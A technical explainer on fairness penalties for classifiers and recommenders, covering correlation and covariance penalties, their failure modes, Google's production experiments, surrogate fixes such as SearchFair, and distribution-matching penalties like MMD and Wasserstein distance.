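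One remedy is to skip the penalty for that batch. Another is to add a small constant to each variance before taking the square root, which keeps the correlation and its derivative finite. Sampling each group separately is better because it prevents the problem. In TensorFlow's *min diff data preparation*, a guide to Google's software, each combined batch contains one batch from the original training data, one from the sensitive group and one from everyone else. This ensures that both groups are present, although a small batch can still give a noisy estimate.

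### What the correlation measures

When the attribute has two values, the correlation has a simple relationship to the gap between the groups' average scores. Let $p$ be the share of examples in group 1, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the two groups' average scores. The average score overall is $p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. Since the attribute is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, the average of attribute times score is $p\,m_1$. The covariance is this average minus the product of the two separate averages:

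$$\text{Cov} = p\,m_1 - p\left[p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0\right] = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

The standard deviation of the attribute is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it and by the standard deviation of the scores gives:

$$r = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sigma_s}$$

The same gap in average scores therefore produces a smaller correlation when one group is rare. The table shows a gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.25:

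| Share of group 1 | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.087 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.040 |

A penalty weight that works for two equal groups may be too weak for a small minority. For a 5% minority, the developer would need to multiply λ by about 2.3 to get the same penalty from the same gap, or by about 5.3 when penalising the covariance. Including equal numbers from both groups in each batch also solves this, because $p$ in the formula is the group's share of the batch, not of the population.

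Unlike correlation, covariance also depends on the scale of the scores. If a model divides every score by ten, the gap between the averages falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the covariance falls tenfold. The standard deviation also falls tenfold, so the correlation stays at 0.20. This is an advantage of correlation, because a model can reduce its covariance without treating anyone differently. In the logistic regression of Zafar and colleagues, halving all the weights halves the covariance and leaves every decision unchanged. The main loss discourages this, because the predicted probabilities move toward 0.5 and become less accurate. A covariance limit of exactly zero prevents it, since half of a nonzero covariance is still not zero.

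A model can also lower the correlation by spreading out the scores within each group, which raises the standard deviation but leaves the gap between the group averages unchanged. With two groups of equal size and a gap of 0.1, raising the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.40 cuts the correlation from 0.20 to 0.125. On true negatives, the main loss again limits this effect, because raising the scores of acceptable comments makes the model less accurate. But a developer who watches only the correlation during training could mistake a wider spread for a smaller gap, so it helps to track the two average scores as well.

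Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a harmless difference look large. Suppose acceptable comments have average scores of 0.010 in one group and 0.002 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and groups of equal size. The correlation is 0.20, the same as for a gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Yet hardly any comments in the first case would score near a removal threshold of 0.8, so the penalty would lower the model's accuracy somewhat to reduce a difference that affects almost nobody.

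If the output is a yes-or-no decision instead of a score, a group's average output is its rate of positive decisions. Zero correlation over everyone is then equivalent to demographic parity, and zero correlation over true negatives is equivalent to equal false positive rates. On the comment site, the removal rates of 12.5% and 24% correspond to a correlation of 0.15 between group and removal. Among acceptable comments, the false positive rates of 5% and 10% correspond to a correlation of about 0.10.

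Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*. Clustering sorts items into several categories without using true labels, and fair clustering tries to spread each group across the clusters in the same proportions as everyone else. When every item belongs wholly to one cluster, their covariance measure equals the largest difference between a group's proportions and the overall ones, with each difference weighted by the group's share of the data. They weight by group share because a group with only a few members cannot match the overall proportions exactly and would otherwise dominate the measure.

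The equality holds only for all-or-nothing assignments, but Lee and colleagues let each item belong partly to several clusters so that they can train with gradient descent. The correlation penalty uses scores instead of decisions for the same reason, so a correlation of zero guarantees only equal average scores. Among true negatives, equal average scores are called balance for the negative class. They don't guarantee equal false positive rates, because two groups with the same average can still have very different shares of comments scoring above 0.8.

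Google's descriptions of the penalty overstate what it achieves. Prost and Beutel wrote that it essentially makes both the average and the variance of the scores equal across groups. TensorFlow's documentation makes a stronger claim, that the penalty is guaranteed to be zero "if and only if" the two distributions are indistinguishable. The algebra contradicts both claims. The formula includes the variance of all the scores together but not the variance within each group, and the correlation is zero whenever the two groups' averages match, even if one group's scores vary and the other's do not. Prost and colleagues correctly wrote that correlation is not a sufficient test of independence, but they also said that it matches the variance.

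### The production classifier

Beutel and colleagues tested the penalty on Google's product-policy classifier. The model learned to predict the raters' average score for each item, with squared error as its main loss. Ratings were expensive, so only a small fraction of the items were rated, and few of those broke the policy.

The researchers compared each of two sensitive groups, which they did not identify, with everyone outside that group. They averaged their results over ten training runs. For Group 1, the table shows the group's false positive rate divided by the rate for everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

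| Model | False positive ratio, Group 1 |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.44 |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 1.04 |
| Neural network with correlation penalty | 1.05 |

The largest improvement came from replacing the linear model with a neural network, before the team used any fairness method. This cut Group 1's excess from 162% to 44%, and the correlation penalty then cut it to 5%. The network also lowered Group 1's own false positive rate. A developer with a crude model should therefore try a better one before adding a penalty, though this does not always help. For Group 2, the neural network reduced the ratio from 1.76 to 1.25, but false positive rates rose both in the group and outside it.

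In the adversarial version, the second model tried to predict group membership from the network's last hidden layer. This worked as well as the correlation penalty, since the difference between 1.04 and 1.05 is too small to matter. Beutel and colleagues preferred the penalty because adversarial training was sometimes unstable. They gave no figure for this, such as the share of failed runs, so the evidence that the penalty is more stable is mostly their own experience.

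There is a mathematical reason to expect the penalty to be more stable. Suppose the second model received only the score and could only fit a straight line to predict the attribute. The line with the least squared error would explain a share $r^2$ of the variation in the attribute. The correlation formula gives this share directly, so nobody has to train a second model or keep the two models in balance. However, a straight line detects only a difference in averages. A more flexible adversary, if it trains properly, could also detect differences in the shape of the groups' score distributions when their averages are the same.

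The team also checked whether a penalty for one group would help the other. When they penalised the correlation for Group 1 only, Group 2's ratio fell slightly, from 1.37 to 1.31. They did not explain why this starting ratio differs from the 1.25 they gave for the neural network without a penalty. The benefit was small either way, so a developer who cares about several groups should not rely on a penalty for one group to help the others.

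When the researchers added a separate penalty for each group, Group 2's ratio fell to 1.11, but the group's false positive rate did not fall. The ratio must therefore have improved because the rate for everyone else rose. Beutel and colleagues acknowledged this and said future work should make the model more accurate for the group as well as close the gap.

The team also reported much higher ratios for the original linear model, 5.3 for Group 1 and 2.18 for Group 2. These figures come from a different sample, in which items appeared in proportion to how much people used them, so the fair comparison for Group 1 is from 2.62 to 1.05, not from 5.3 to 1.05.

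The experiment is good evidence that the penalty can nearly close a gap in false positive rates in a real system, even though the theory guarantees only equal average scores. Its main limitation is that the researchers did not report how the penalty changed accuracy, so developers can't tell how much accuracy to expect to lose. The researchers also gave only ratios of false positive rates, not the rates themselves, because Google considered the measurements sensitive. A ratio of 1.05 could mean rates of 10.5% and 10%, or of 0.105% and 0.1%.

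### The recommender system

A recommender system ranks items, such as articles or videos, so it has no threshold that separates good decisions from bad ones. An item with a predicted 60% chance of a click may come first or twentieth, depending on the other items. In the same year, an overlapping Google team adapted the correlation penalty to this problem in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They examined whether a large production system was ranking one group's items, about 0.2% of the total, too low.

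The researchers' measure uses pairs of items that the system could show to the same user. If the user clicks only one item, the system should have ranked that item higher, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it did. The researchers compared the accuracy for clicks on the group's items with the accuracy for clicks on other items. They also separated the pairs by how much the user engaged with the clicked item, because a measure based on clicks alone might favour clickbait. If the accuracy is equal at every level of engagement, clicked items from the group have the same average position in the ranking as other clicked items.

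Accuracy over all pairs can hide a serious bias, so the team also separated pairs within a group from pairs between groups. Suppose there are three items from group A and three from group B. In one case, the system ranks them A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and the user clicks A1. In another, it ranks them A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, and the user clicks B1. In both cases the clicked item is above two of the other five, so the accuracy is 40%. But A1 is above two of the three items from group B, while B1 is below every item from group A.

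To collect pairs, the team chose two relevant items at random for a small percentage of requests and showed them in the second and third positions, in random order. The team randomized because people tend to click whatever the system already ranks highly, which makes ordinary click records a poor source of pairs. They recorded the pair whenever the user clicked one of the two items, then used half of the pairs for the penalty and half to evaluate the model.

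The penalty is the absolute correlation between two quantities, which the team calculated for each pair:

$$M = \text{score}_{\text{clicked}} - \text{score}_{\text{unclicked}}, \qquad D = a_{\text{clicked}} - a_{\text{unclicked}}$$

$M$ is the margin by which the model scored the clicked item above the unclicked one. When the two items come from different groups, $D$ is 1 if the clicked item belongs to the sensitive group and −1 if it does not. Because $D$ has only two values, the earlier algebra applies, and the correlation is zero exactly when the average margin is the same for clicks on both groups' items. As with the classifier, the penalty only approximates the goal of equal pairwise accuracy, which depends on how often the margin is positive, not on its average size.

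For pairs within a group, $D$ is always zero, so the correlation is undefined and the penalty cannot correct a gap within that group. The team applied the penalty only to pairs between groups. They also rebalanced these pairs so that the clicked item came from each group about half the time. This keeps $p$ near 0.5, where a given gap produces the largest correlation.

The results show how much more accurately the system ranked clicked items from outside the sensitive group than clicked items from inside it:

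| Pairs compared | Advantage before | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The original advantage over all pairs was smaller than either of the other two because the sensitive group was so small. Other items competed mostly with one another, so the pairs in which they had the greatest advantage contributed little to their average.

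The penalty almost eliminated the gap between groups but barely changed the gap within groups, as one would expect from the algebra. Beutel and colleagues had a fairly innocent explanation for the gap within groups, which was that the sensitive group's items were more alike and so harder to choose between. That gap disappeared when the team removed pairs of very similar items.

Some of the improvement came from lower accuracy on items outside the group. The original system had ranked clicked items of this kind unusually well when they were paired with items from the group, apparently because it used group differences as a shortcut. With the penalty, its accuracy on those pairs fell to about the level it already had when both items came from outside the group.

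The system also began to show the sensitive group's items more often than their popularity alone would justify. In most pairs with one item from each group, users were less likely to click the sensitive group's item, and the original system ranked that item higher about as often as users clicked it. With the penalty, the system ranked it higher much more often than that. This is another form of the conflict with calibration. A recommender that gives every item the average click rate of its group is perfectly calibrated for each group, but it always places the more popular group first, even for a user who wants an item from the other one. The team considered the extra exposure a reasonable tradeoff for making sure that interested users could find the group's items.

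Overall user engagement did not change in most live experiments. This is weak evidence that the penalty does no harm, because changes to 0.2% of the items could hardly affect total engagement. The main results also come from a single model, which the team picked at random from several test models, rather than from an average over many runs.

Prost and colleagues later reported a similar benefit in a large production recommender. They added up the gaps in pairwise accuracy across levels of user satisfaction. The correlation penalty reduced this total by 60%, though a distribution-matching penalty reduced it more. Overall system performance again did not change.

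## Why zero correlation can leave unequal decisions

Suppose a batch on the comment site contains eight acceptable comments, four from each group:

| Group | Scores | Average | Removed at threshold 0.6 | Removed at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Because the averages are equal, the correlation between score and group is zero, and so is the penalty. Yet at a threshold of 0.6, the false positive rates are 0% and 50%. At 0.4 they are 100% and 50%, so the disadvantage moves to the other group. The penalty does not push the model to change during training in either case.

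The correlation can also be high when the decisions are equal. Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 in one group and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 in the other. At a threshold of 0.6, the site removes one comment in four from each group. But the average scores are 0.25 and 0.60 and the correlation is 0.62, so the model is heavily penalized even though its error rates already match across the groups.

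Zero correlation guarantees only equal averages, but if the scores are probabilities, the average also limits the false positive rate. When acceptable comments have an average score of 0.1, at most an eighth of them can score above 0.8, because an eighth scoring 0.8 would already bring the average to 0.1 even if the rest scored 0. Each group's false positive rate is therefore at most 12.5%, which rules out the most extreme gaps but still allows the gap between 5% and 10% that the site wanted to close.

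### Meeting the constraint without changing the decisions

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) examined covariance limits like the one Zafar and colleagues introduced. These methods replace each yes-or-no decision with the model's raw score, which can be any positive or negative number.

One weakness concerns the intercept, a constant $b$ that the model adds to every score. If $g_i$ is person $i$'s score without it, the sum in the covariance is:

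$$\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(g_i + b) = \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})\,g_i + b\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})$$

The last sum is zero, so the intercept has no effect on the covariance. It has a large effect on decisions, because raising every score by the same amount is equivalent to lowering the threshold. Changing only the intercept can turn a classifier that accepts nobody into one that accepts everybody, with the same covariance throughout, although the classifiers in between may have large gaps in their decisions. The correlation has the same weakness, since adding a constant does not change the standard deviation either. A team that adjusts its threshold after training should therefore measure the error rates again.

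A flexible model can also meet the constraint by changing a few scores by large amounts. Suppose the raw scores in a group of 1,000 people average 0.5 higher than those in the other group. Lowering five of the higher group's scores by 100 each makes the averages equal but changes at most five decisions.

Lohaus and colleagues found this pattern with 1,000 training points from the Adult dataset. They used a kernel model, which scores each person by similarity to the training examples and can draw a very irregular boundary. They varied the covariance limit and the strength of ordinary regularisation, a term in the training loss that discourages complicated models. Tightening the covariance limit narrowed the gap in positive decisions only when regularisation was strong enough to keep the model simple. The gap therefore depended more on the strength of regularisation than on the covariance limit.

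They then set the limit to zero and compared linear and flexible models on six datasets, with ten runs on each. The table shows test results for three of the datasets, with and without the constraint. Dutch is a census dataset. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the models used a list of labelled attributes to classify each photograph as smiling or not. The sensitive attribute was sex in all three.

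| Dataset | Model | Gap in average raw score | Gap in positive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Linear | 0.86 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.00 |
| Adult | Flexible | 0.52 → 0.02 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| Dutch | Linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.03 |
| Dutch | Flexible | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| CelebA | Linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| CelebA | Flexible | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.20 → 0.17 |

The constraint nearly removed the gap in average scores every time, but with flexible models most of the gap in decisions remained. Flexibility cannot fully explain this, because the linear model also failed on CelebA. The linear model got a perfect result on Adult, but only by giving almost everyone the same prediction.

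### SearchFair

With the remedy that Lohaus and colleagues propose, SearchFair, the developer measures the real gap after each round of training and adjusts the penalty weight λ accordingly. Each round minimises:

$$L_{\text{main}}(f) + \lambda\,R(f) + \beta\,\Omega(f)$$

Here $\Omega$ is ordinary regularisation with strength β, and $R$ is a convex approximation of the gap between the groups. Unlike an absolute-value penalty, $R$ can be negative, so increasing λ can push the model past equality to favour the other group.

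The team proved that, for a fixed β, the real gap changes continuously as λ changes, so if the gap is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere between them. SearchFair finds that point by binary search. The developer trains a model at the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half in which the gap changes sign, and repeats. In the experiments, λ = 0 and λ = 1 usually gave gaps of opposite sign, and ten halvings were enough.

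On CelebA, SearchFair cut the gap in decisions to 0.02 for the linear model and 0.01 for the flexible one, while their error rates rose from 16% to 19% and from 15% to 17%, respectively. The linear model still had a gap of 0.42 in average raw score, so a covariance penalty would have continued to penalize it even though its decisions were already almost equal across groups.

The guarantee covers equality but not accuracy, and on Adult, SearchFair also gave almost everyone the same prediction. The guarantee applies to the gap in the whole population, which developers can only estimate from a sample. It also requires a strongly convex training objective, which rules out deep neural networks.

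In *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, Bendekgey and Sudderth add that there may not be two values of λ with gaps of opposite sign, in which case the search cannot find a λ that brings the gap to zero. They also tried SearchFair with kernel models on a set of face photographs. It reached a gap of zero on the training data but not on the test data, and the kernel models were much less accurate than deep networks.

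### Points far from the decision boundary

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, give a more general account of why surrogates fail. Let $\hat{y}$ be a person's decision, 1 or 0, and let $\phi$ be the surrogate that replaces it during training. With a bar for a group's average, the real gap splits into two parts:

$$\overline{\hat{y}}_1 - \overline{\hat{y}}_0 = \left(\overline{\phi}_1 - \overline{\phi}_0\right) + \left(\overline{(\hat{y}-\phi)}_1 - \overline{(\hat{y}-\phi)}_0\right)$$

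The penalty reduces the first part but does not control the second, which Yao and colleagues call the surrogate-fairness gap.

In the covariance method, $\phi$ is the signed distance from the decision boundary, which has no upper limit. Someone at a distance of 10 adds ten times as much to the group's average as someone at a distance of 1, although each of them receives one positive decision. A few people far from the boundary can therefore dominate the penalty. When Yao and colleagues trained logistic regressions, they classed 7.61% of people in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS (a dataset of criminal defendants) and 0.82% in the bank marketing data as "large margin points". Almost all of these points were on the positive side of the boundary.

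A single outlier can make a model trained with a linear penalty much less accurate. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a logistic regression with this penalty on artificial data, choosing the penalty weight to reduce the gap in positive decisions to 0.03. The model was 74% accurate. They then added one point about a hundred times as far out as the rest, which the unpenalised model already classified correctly. At the same gap of 0.03, accuracy fell to 53%.

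Their penalty was signed, so training could lower the total loss without limit by pushing the distant point further out. This cannot happen with the absolute value of a correlation, which never falls below zero. But a distant point can still cancel out a difference between the other members of the two groups.

Yao and colleagues recommend a bounded surrogate, the sigmoid $\sigma(wd) = 1/(1+e^{-wd})$, where $d$ is the signed distance and $w$ sets the steepness. It stays between 0 and 1 however far away a person is. If it is within γ of the true decision for everybody, each group's average surrogate is within γ of its real decision rate, and so:

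$$|\text{real gap}| \le |\text{surrogate gap}| + 2\gamma$$

Khatti and colleagues restate this bound with γ in place of 2γ, which makes it too tight. Suppose a model accepts everyone in group 1 with a surrogate value of 0.9 and rejects everyone in group 0 with a value of 0.1. The real gap is 1, the surrogate gap is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, so their bound would wrongly limit the real gap to 0.9.

A sigmoid approximates the decision poorly near the boundary, where its value is about 0.5 whatever the decision. A steeper sigmoid leaves fewer people in this zone, but it is almost flat everywhere else, so it provides little gradient for training. Yao and colleagues prove a looser bound that allows for a few people near the boundary, so the sigmoid need not be extremely steep. They tried steepness values from 1 to 16 and picked the one that gave the fairest results on validation data.

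They also propose a "balanced surrogate", which corrects a poor surrogate between rounds of training. After each round, the developer calculates the multiplier for one group's surrogate that would make the surrogate gap equal the real gap, then uses a smoothed version of it in the next round.

The table shows the gap in positive decisions on test data, with accuracy in brackets. All the models are linear.

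| Penalty | Adult | Bank marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 (83.8%) | 0.192 (91.0%) | 0.281 (66.6%) |
| Linear | 0.060 (81.0%) | 0.037 (89.2%) | 0.039 (63.6%) |
| Linear, balanced | 0.053 (81.5%) | 0.032 (89.1%) | 0.035 (62.6%) |
| Sigmoid with chosen steepness | 0.029 (80.5%) | 0.014 (88.9%) | 0.030 (62.7%) |

The sigmoid gave a smaller gap than the linear penalty on every dataset, but the evidence is strong only for Adult. On the other two, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. The sigmoid models were also slightly less accurate, so part of their advantage may come from giving up more accuracy rather than from a better surrogate. Balancing made little difference to the linear penalty, but on Adult it raised the sigmoid's gap from 0.029 to 0.037.

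Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022) designed *SLIDE*, a surrogate constraint that guarantees the trained model satisfies the real fairness constraint as the amount of data grows.

### Probabilities or logits

A neural network for classification usually produces a raw number called a logit, which a sigmoid converts into a probability. A developer can compute the correlation on either one, but probabilities are the better default because they are bounded.

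Probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.9999 correspond to logits of 0, 4.6 and 9.2, so in logits the step from 0.99 to 0.9999 is as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.99. But the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 should hardly matter, because at a threshold of 0.8 the site removes comments with either score. Using probabilities also makes it harder to meet the constraint by changing only a few scores. No probability can fall by more than 1, so to lower the average by 0.1 in a group of 1,000, a model has to change at least 100 scores.

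Logits have the advantage of keeping the constraint convex in a linear model, as in the method of Zafar and colleagues. They also avoid a problem with small gradients. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so a penalty on probabilities has little effect on the acceptable comments that the model is most confident about removing. Neural network training is not convex anyway, so for most developers only the gradient problem matters, though the main loss already has a large gradient for confident mistakes.

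Equal average probabilities can still leave unequal decisions, as the eight comments at the start of this section show. An experiment by Khatti and colleagues also supports this. They limited the ratio between two groups' selection rates on Adult and on a dataset of law students, using a sigmoid as the surrogate. Their models output probabilities, so no output was more than 1 away from the threshold, and an ordinary sigmoid is nearly a straight line over such a short range. They were in effect constraining average probabilities, and the real ratio fell well short of the target. When they multiplied each output's distance from the threshold by 50 before applying the sigmoid, the real ratio closely matched the target.

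### When the penalty should work

Defenders of the correlation penalty can reply that it often works in practice, even if zero correlation can in theory leave unequal decisions. In Google's production classifier, it almost closed the gap in false positive rates. In tests by Yao and colleagues, even the linear penalty on unbounded distances removed 67% of the gap on Adult, 81% on the bank data and 86% on COMPAS.

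Tuning can also make the linear penalty work. When Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularisation strength and other settings for fairness as well as accuracy, the covariance methods became as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, though the linear model still failed on CelebA. They object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the tuning produced the fairness. The distinction matters for understanding the method, but a developer who has measured a small gap on new data can accept the model either way.

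The penalty is most likely to work when the groups' score distributions have similar shapes. If one group's distribution is the other's shifted up or down, equalizing the averages also equalizes the whole distributions and the error rates.

Small differences in shape matter most when the threshold is far from the average. Suppose acceptable comments in both groups have normally distributed scores with an average of 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.16 in one group and 0.20 in the other. At a threshold of 0.4, the false positive rate is 50% in both. At 0.8, it is 0.6% in one group and 2.3% in the other, almost four times as high. Many moderation systems are particularly prone to this problem because they remove only a small share of content and so use high thresholds.

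Bounded scores and less flexible models also help, since both make it difficult to equalise the averages by changing only a few people's scores. The risk is greatest for large networks trained from scratch. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained one on the CelebA photographs with a linear penalty on logits, the model broke down almost immediately, and its average log-likelihood was 1,000 times worse than with other surrogates. The problem was milder in networks that started from pre-trained models. Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect that pre-training makes a network less likely to learn features that lower the penalty but are useless for prediction.

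### Checks that reveal the failure

A developer can detect this problem by measuring both the correlation and the actual gap in false positive rates on held-out data. The penalty is ineffective if the correlation falls toward zero as the penalty weight rises but the gap barely changes.

A developer can also check thresholds other than the current one. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, measure unfairness as the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of the protected group that scores above the threshold and the share of everyone who does. A developer concerned with false positives can compute this maximum using only examples whose true label is negative, and compare the two groups with each other instead of comparing one with everyone. For the eight comments, this gives a gap of 50 percentage points, even though the correlation is zero.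 Plotting each group's scores shows whether the cause is a difference in spread, a second peak or a few extreme values.

To test for extreme values, the developer can remove the most extreme 1% of scores in each group and recompute the correlation. In the earlier example, five large changes hid a difference of 0.5 between two groups of 1,000, and this test would reveal it.

The penalty can damage a model without changing its accuracy much. On the Adult dataset, Bendekgey and Sudderth found that a linear penalty with a weight above about 0.066 gave the model an extreme coefficient for people in protective service jobs. Accuracy hardly changed because these people make up only 4% of the data, but the log-likelihood became much worse. Measuring the main loss on held-out data for each subgroup would reveal this problem.

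Finally, the developer can keep the penalty weight fixed and retrain with stronger ordinary regularisation. If the real gap shrinks much more than it did when the penalty weight increased, the earlier model was probably flexible enough to satisfy the penalty without changing many decisions.

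## Matching whole score distributions

A distribution-matching penalty is zero only when both groups' scores have the same distribution, so a model cannot satisfy it just by making the averages equal. Of the eight acceptable comments in the previous section, the four from group 0 all scored 0.5, while group 1 had two scores of 0.2 and two of 0.8. The correlation was zero, but any distribution-matching penalty is positive. Its size depends on how it measures the difference between the distributions.

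### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares scores in pairs. It uses a kernel, a function that gives two scores a similarity of 1 when they are equal and closer to 0 the further apart they are. Prost and colleagues tried two kernels, including the Gaussian:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{l^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $l$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For $m$ scores $x_i$ from group 0 and $n$ scores $y_j$ from group 1, the penalty has three terms:

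$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the third is twice the average similarity between the groups. If the distributions are the same, scores are as similar between groups as within them, and the terms cancel. (The formula gives the square of the MMD, which is usually what developers penalise.)

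For the eight comments, with a width of 0.5, the calculation is as follows:

1. Within group 0, all the scores are equal, so the average similarity is 1.
2. Within group 1, half of the pairs are equal, counting each score paired with itself. The other half are 0.6 apart and have a similarity of 0.237. The average is 0.618.
3. Between the groups, every pair is 0.3 apart, with a similarity of 0.698.
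4. The penalty is 1 + 0.618 − 2 × 0.698, or about 0.22.

### Why the kernel width matters

The same eight scores give very different penalties at other widths. The last column of the table shows how quickly the penalty falls as group 1's scores move toward 0.5, and training responds to this rate.

| Kernel width | Similarity within group 1 | Similarity between groups | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
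| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.0001 | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.698 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 |

At a width of 0.1, the penalty is large, but its slope is about 150 times smaller than at a width of 0.5. Scores 0.3 apart already count as almost completely different, so moving them slightly closer barely changes the penalty. The penalty therefore provides little guidance during training on how to reduce the difference.

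At a width of 5, all the scores look nearly identical. When the kernel is much wider than the range of scores, the penalty is approximately

$$\text{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{2\,(m_1 - m_0)^2}{l^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the groups' average scores. A very wide kernel thus turns MMD back into a penalty on averages, with the same weakness as correlation. At this width, a gap of 0.1 between the averages would give a penalty of 0.0008, about 20 times the penalty for the eight comments.

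Prost and colleagues tested a range of widths on Adult, at penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 5. Accuracy fell slightly as they reduced the width from 10 to 0.1, and sharply below 0.1. The gap in false positive rates was smallest at intermediate widths. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's scores, gave the best trade-off. They suggest using the standard deviation as a guide on other data. Liu and colleagues instead use the median heuristic, which sets the width to the median distance between pairs of scores.

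The two rules give similar widths for the eight comments, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.21 and a median distance of 0.3. The formula for the Gaussian kernel varies between papers. Liu and colleagues divide the squared distance by $2\sigma^2$ instead of $l^2$, so their width of 0.3 corresponds to $l$ = 0.42. A developer who copies a width from a paper should check which formula it uses. The scores of true negatives also tend to move closer to zero as a classifier improves, so a width that worked early in training may later be too large.

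### Wasserstein and energy distances

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If the groups have equal numbers of scores, you can calculate it by sorting each group, pairing the scores in order and averaging the absolute differences. In the example, each 0.5 is paired with a 0.2 or a 0.8, so the distance is 0.3.

This distance is also easy to interpret in terms of decisions. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, describe it as the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves. If $R_1(t)$ and $R_0(t)$ are the shares of each group that score above a threshold $t$, and scores lie between 0 and 1, then:

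$$W = \int_0^1 \left|R_1(t) - R_0(t)\right| dt$$

Among true negatives, these shares are the false positive rates, so the Wasserstein distance is the average gap in false positive rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For the eight comments, the gap is 50 percentage points at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 and zero elsewhere, so the average is again 0.3.

The gap between average scores is the same integral without the absolute value. With a threshold below 0.5, the site would remove more of group 0's comments, and with one above 0.5, it would remove more of group 1's. These differences cancel in the integral, so the correlation doesn't reflect them.

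Rychener and colleagues prefer the energy distance, which squares the gap at each threshold, adds up the squares, and doubles the total. It is a form of MMD whose kernel is based on plain distance, so it has no kernel width to tune. For the eight comments, it also happens to be 0.3.

An earlier penalty in this family is the "prejudice remover" that Kamishima and colleagues proposed in 2012. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's prediction reveals about their group:

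$$I(\hat{Y};A) = \sum_{\hat{y},a} p(\hat{y},a)\log\frac{p(\hat{y},a)}{p(\hat{y})\,p(a)}$$

Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so to match whole distributions, the developer has to apply it to the scores themselves. The formula above applies it to yes-or-no predictions. If training estimates the rates of those predictions from average probabilities, the penalty is zero for the eight comments, just like the correlation.

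### MMD compared with correlation

Prost and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained a neural network on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units and trained on batches of 256. They applied each penalty only to true negatives, varied its weight, and averaged twenty training runs at each setting. Without a penalty, the model was 84.5% accurate and had a false positive rate gap of 0.12 or 0.14 (the paper gives both figures).

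The correlation and MMD penalties gave similar results at small weights, but their results diverged as the weight increased. The researchers also compared them in two of Google's production systems.

| Test | Correlation | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: smallest gap in false positive rates | 0.02 | Below 0.01 |
| Adult: accuracy at that gap | About 65% | Above 83% |
| Production classifier: ratio of false positive rates | 5.22 | 2.82 |
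| Production recommender: reduction in total ranking gap | 60% | 86% |

The two kernels tested, Gaussian and Laplace, gave similar results on Adult, so the kernel's shape seems to matter less than its width.

Prost and colleagues suggest that correlation fell short because it matches only the mean and variance of the two groups' scores, though as explained earlier, it matches only the means. That could explain why a gap of 0.02 remained, but it does not easily explain the fall in accuracy to 65%. About 75% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would have no gap and be about 75% accurate, much better than the correlation model. The cause may be the loophole described earlier, in which a model lowers the correlation by spreading out its scores. At a very high weight, this could push some true negatives above the threshold. Prost and colleagues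 did not test this explanation. If it is right, part of MMD's advantage on Adult comes from avoiding a flaw in how correlation is scaled, and a penalty on the plain gap between averages might have done better.

With MMD, the production classifier's false positive rate was still almost three times as high for the protected group as for the majority. MMD did better than the correlation penalty, but the researchers did not report the ratio without a penalty, so it is unclear how much either one helped. Neither penalty changed performance on the main task.

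In the recommender, MMD replaced correlation in the pairwise ranking penalty described earlier. It removed 65% of the gap that the correlation penalty had left, bringing the total reduction to 86%. These results are strong, but the researchers reported no repeated runs or margins of error for the production systems.

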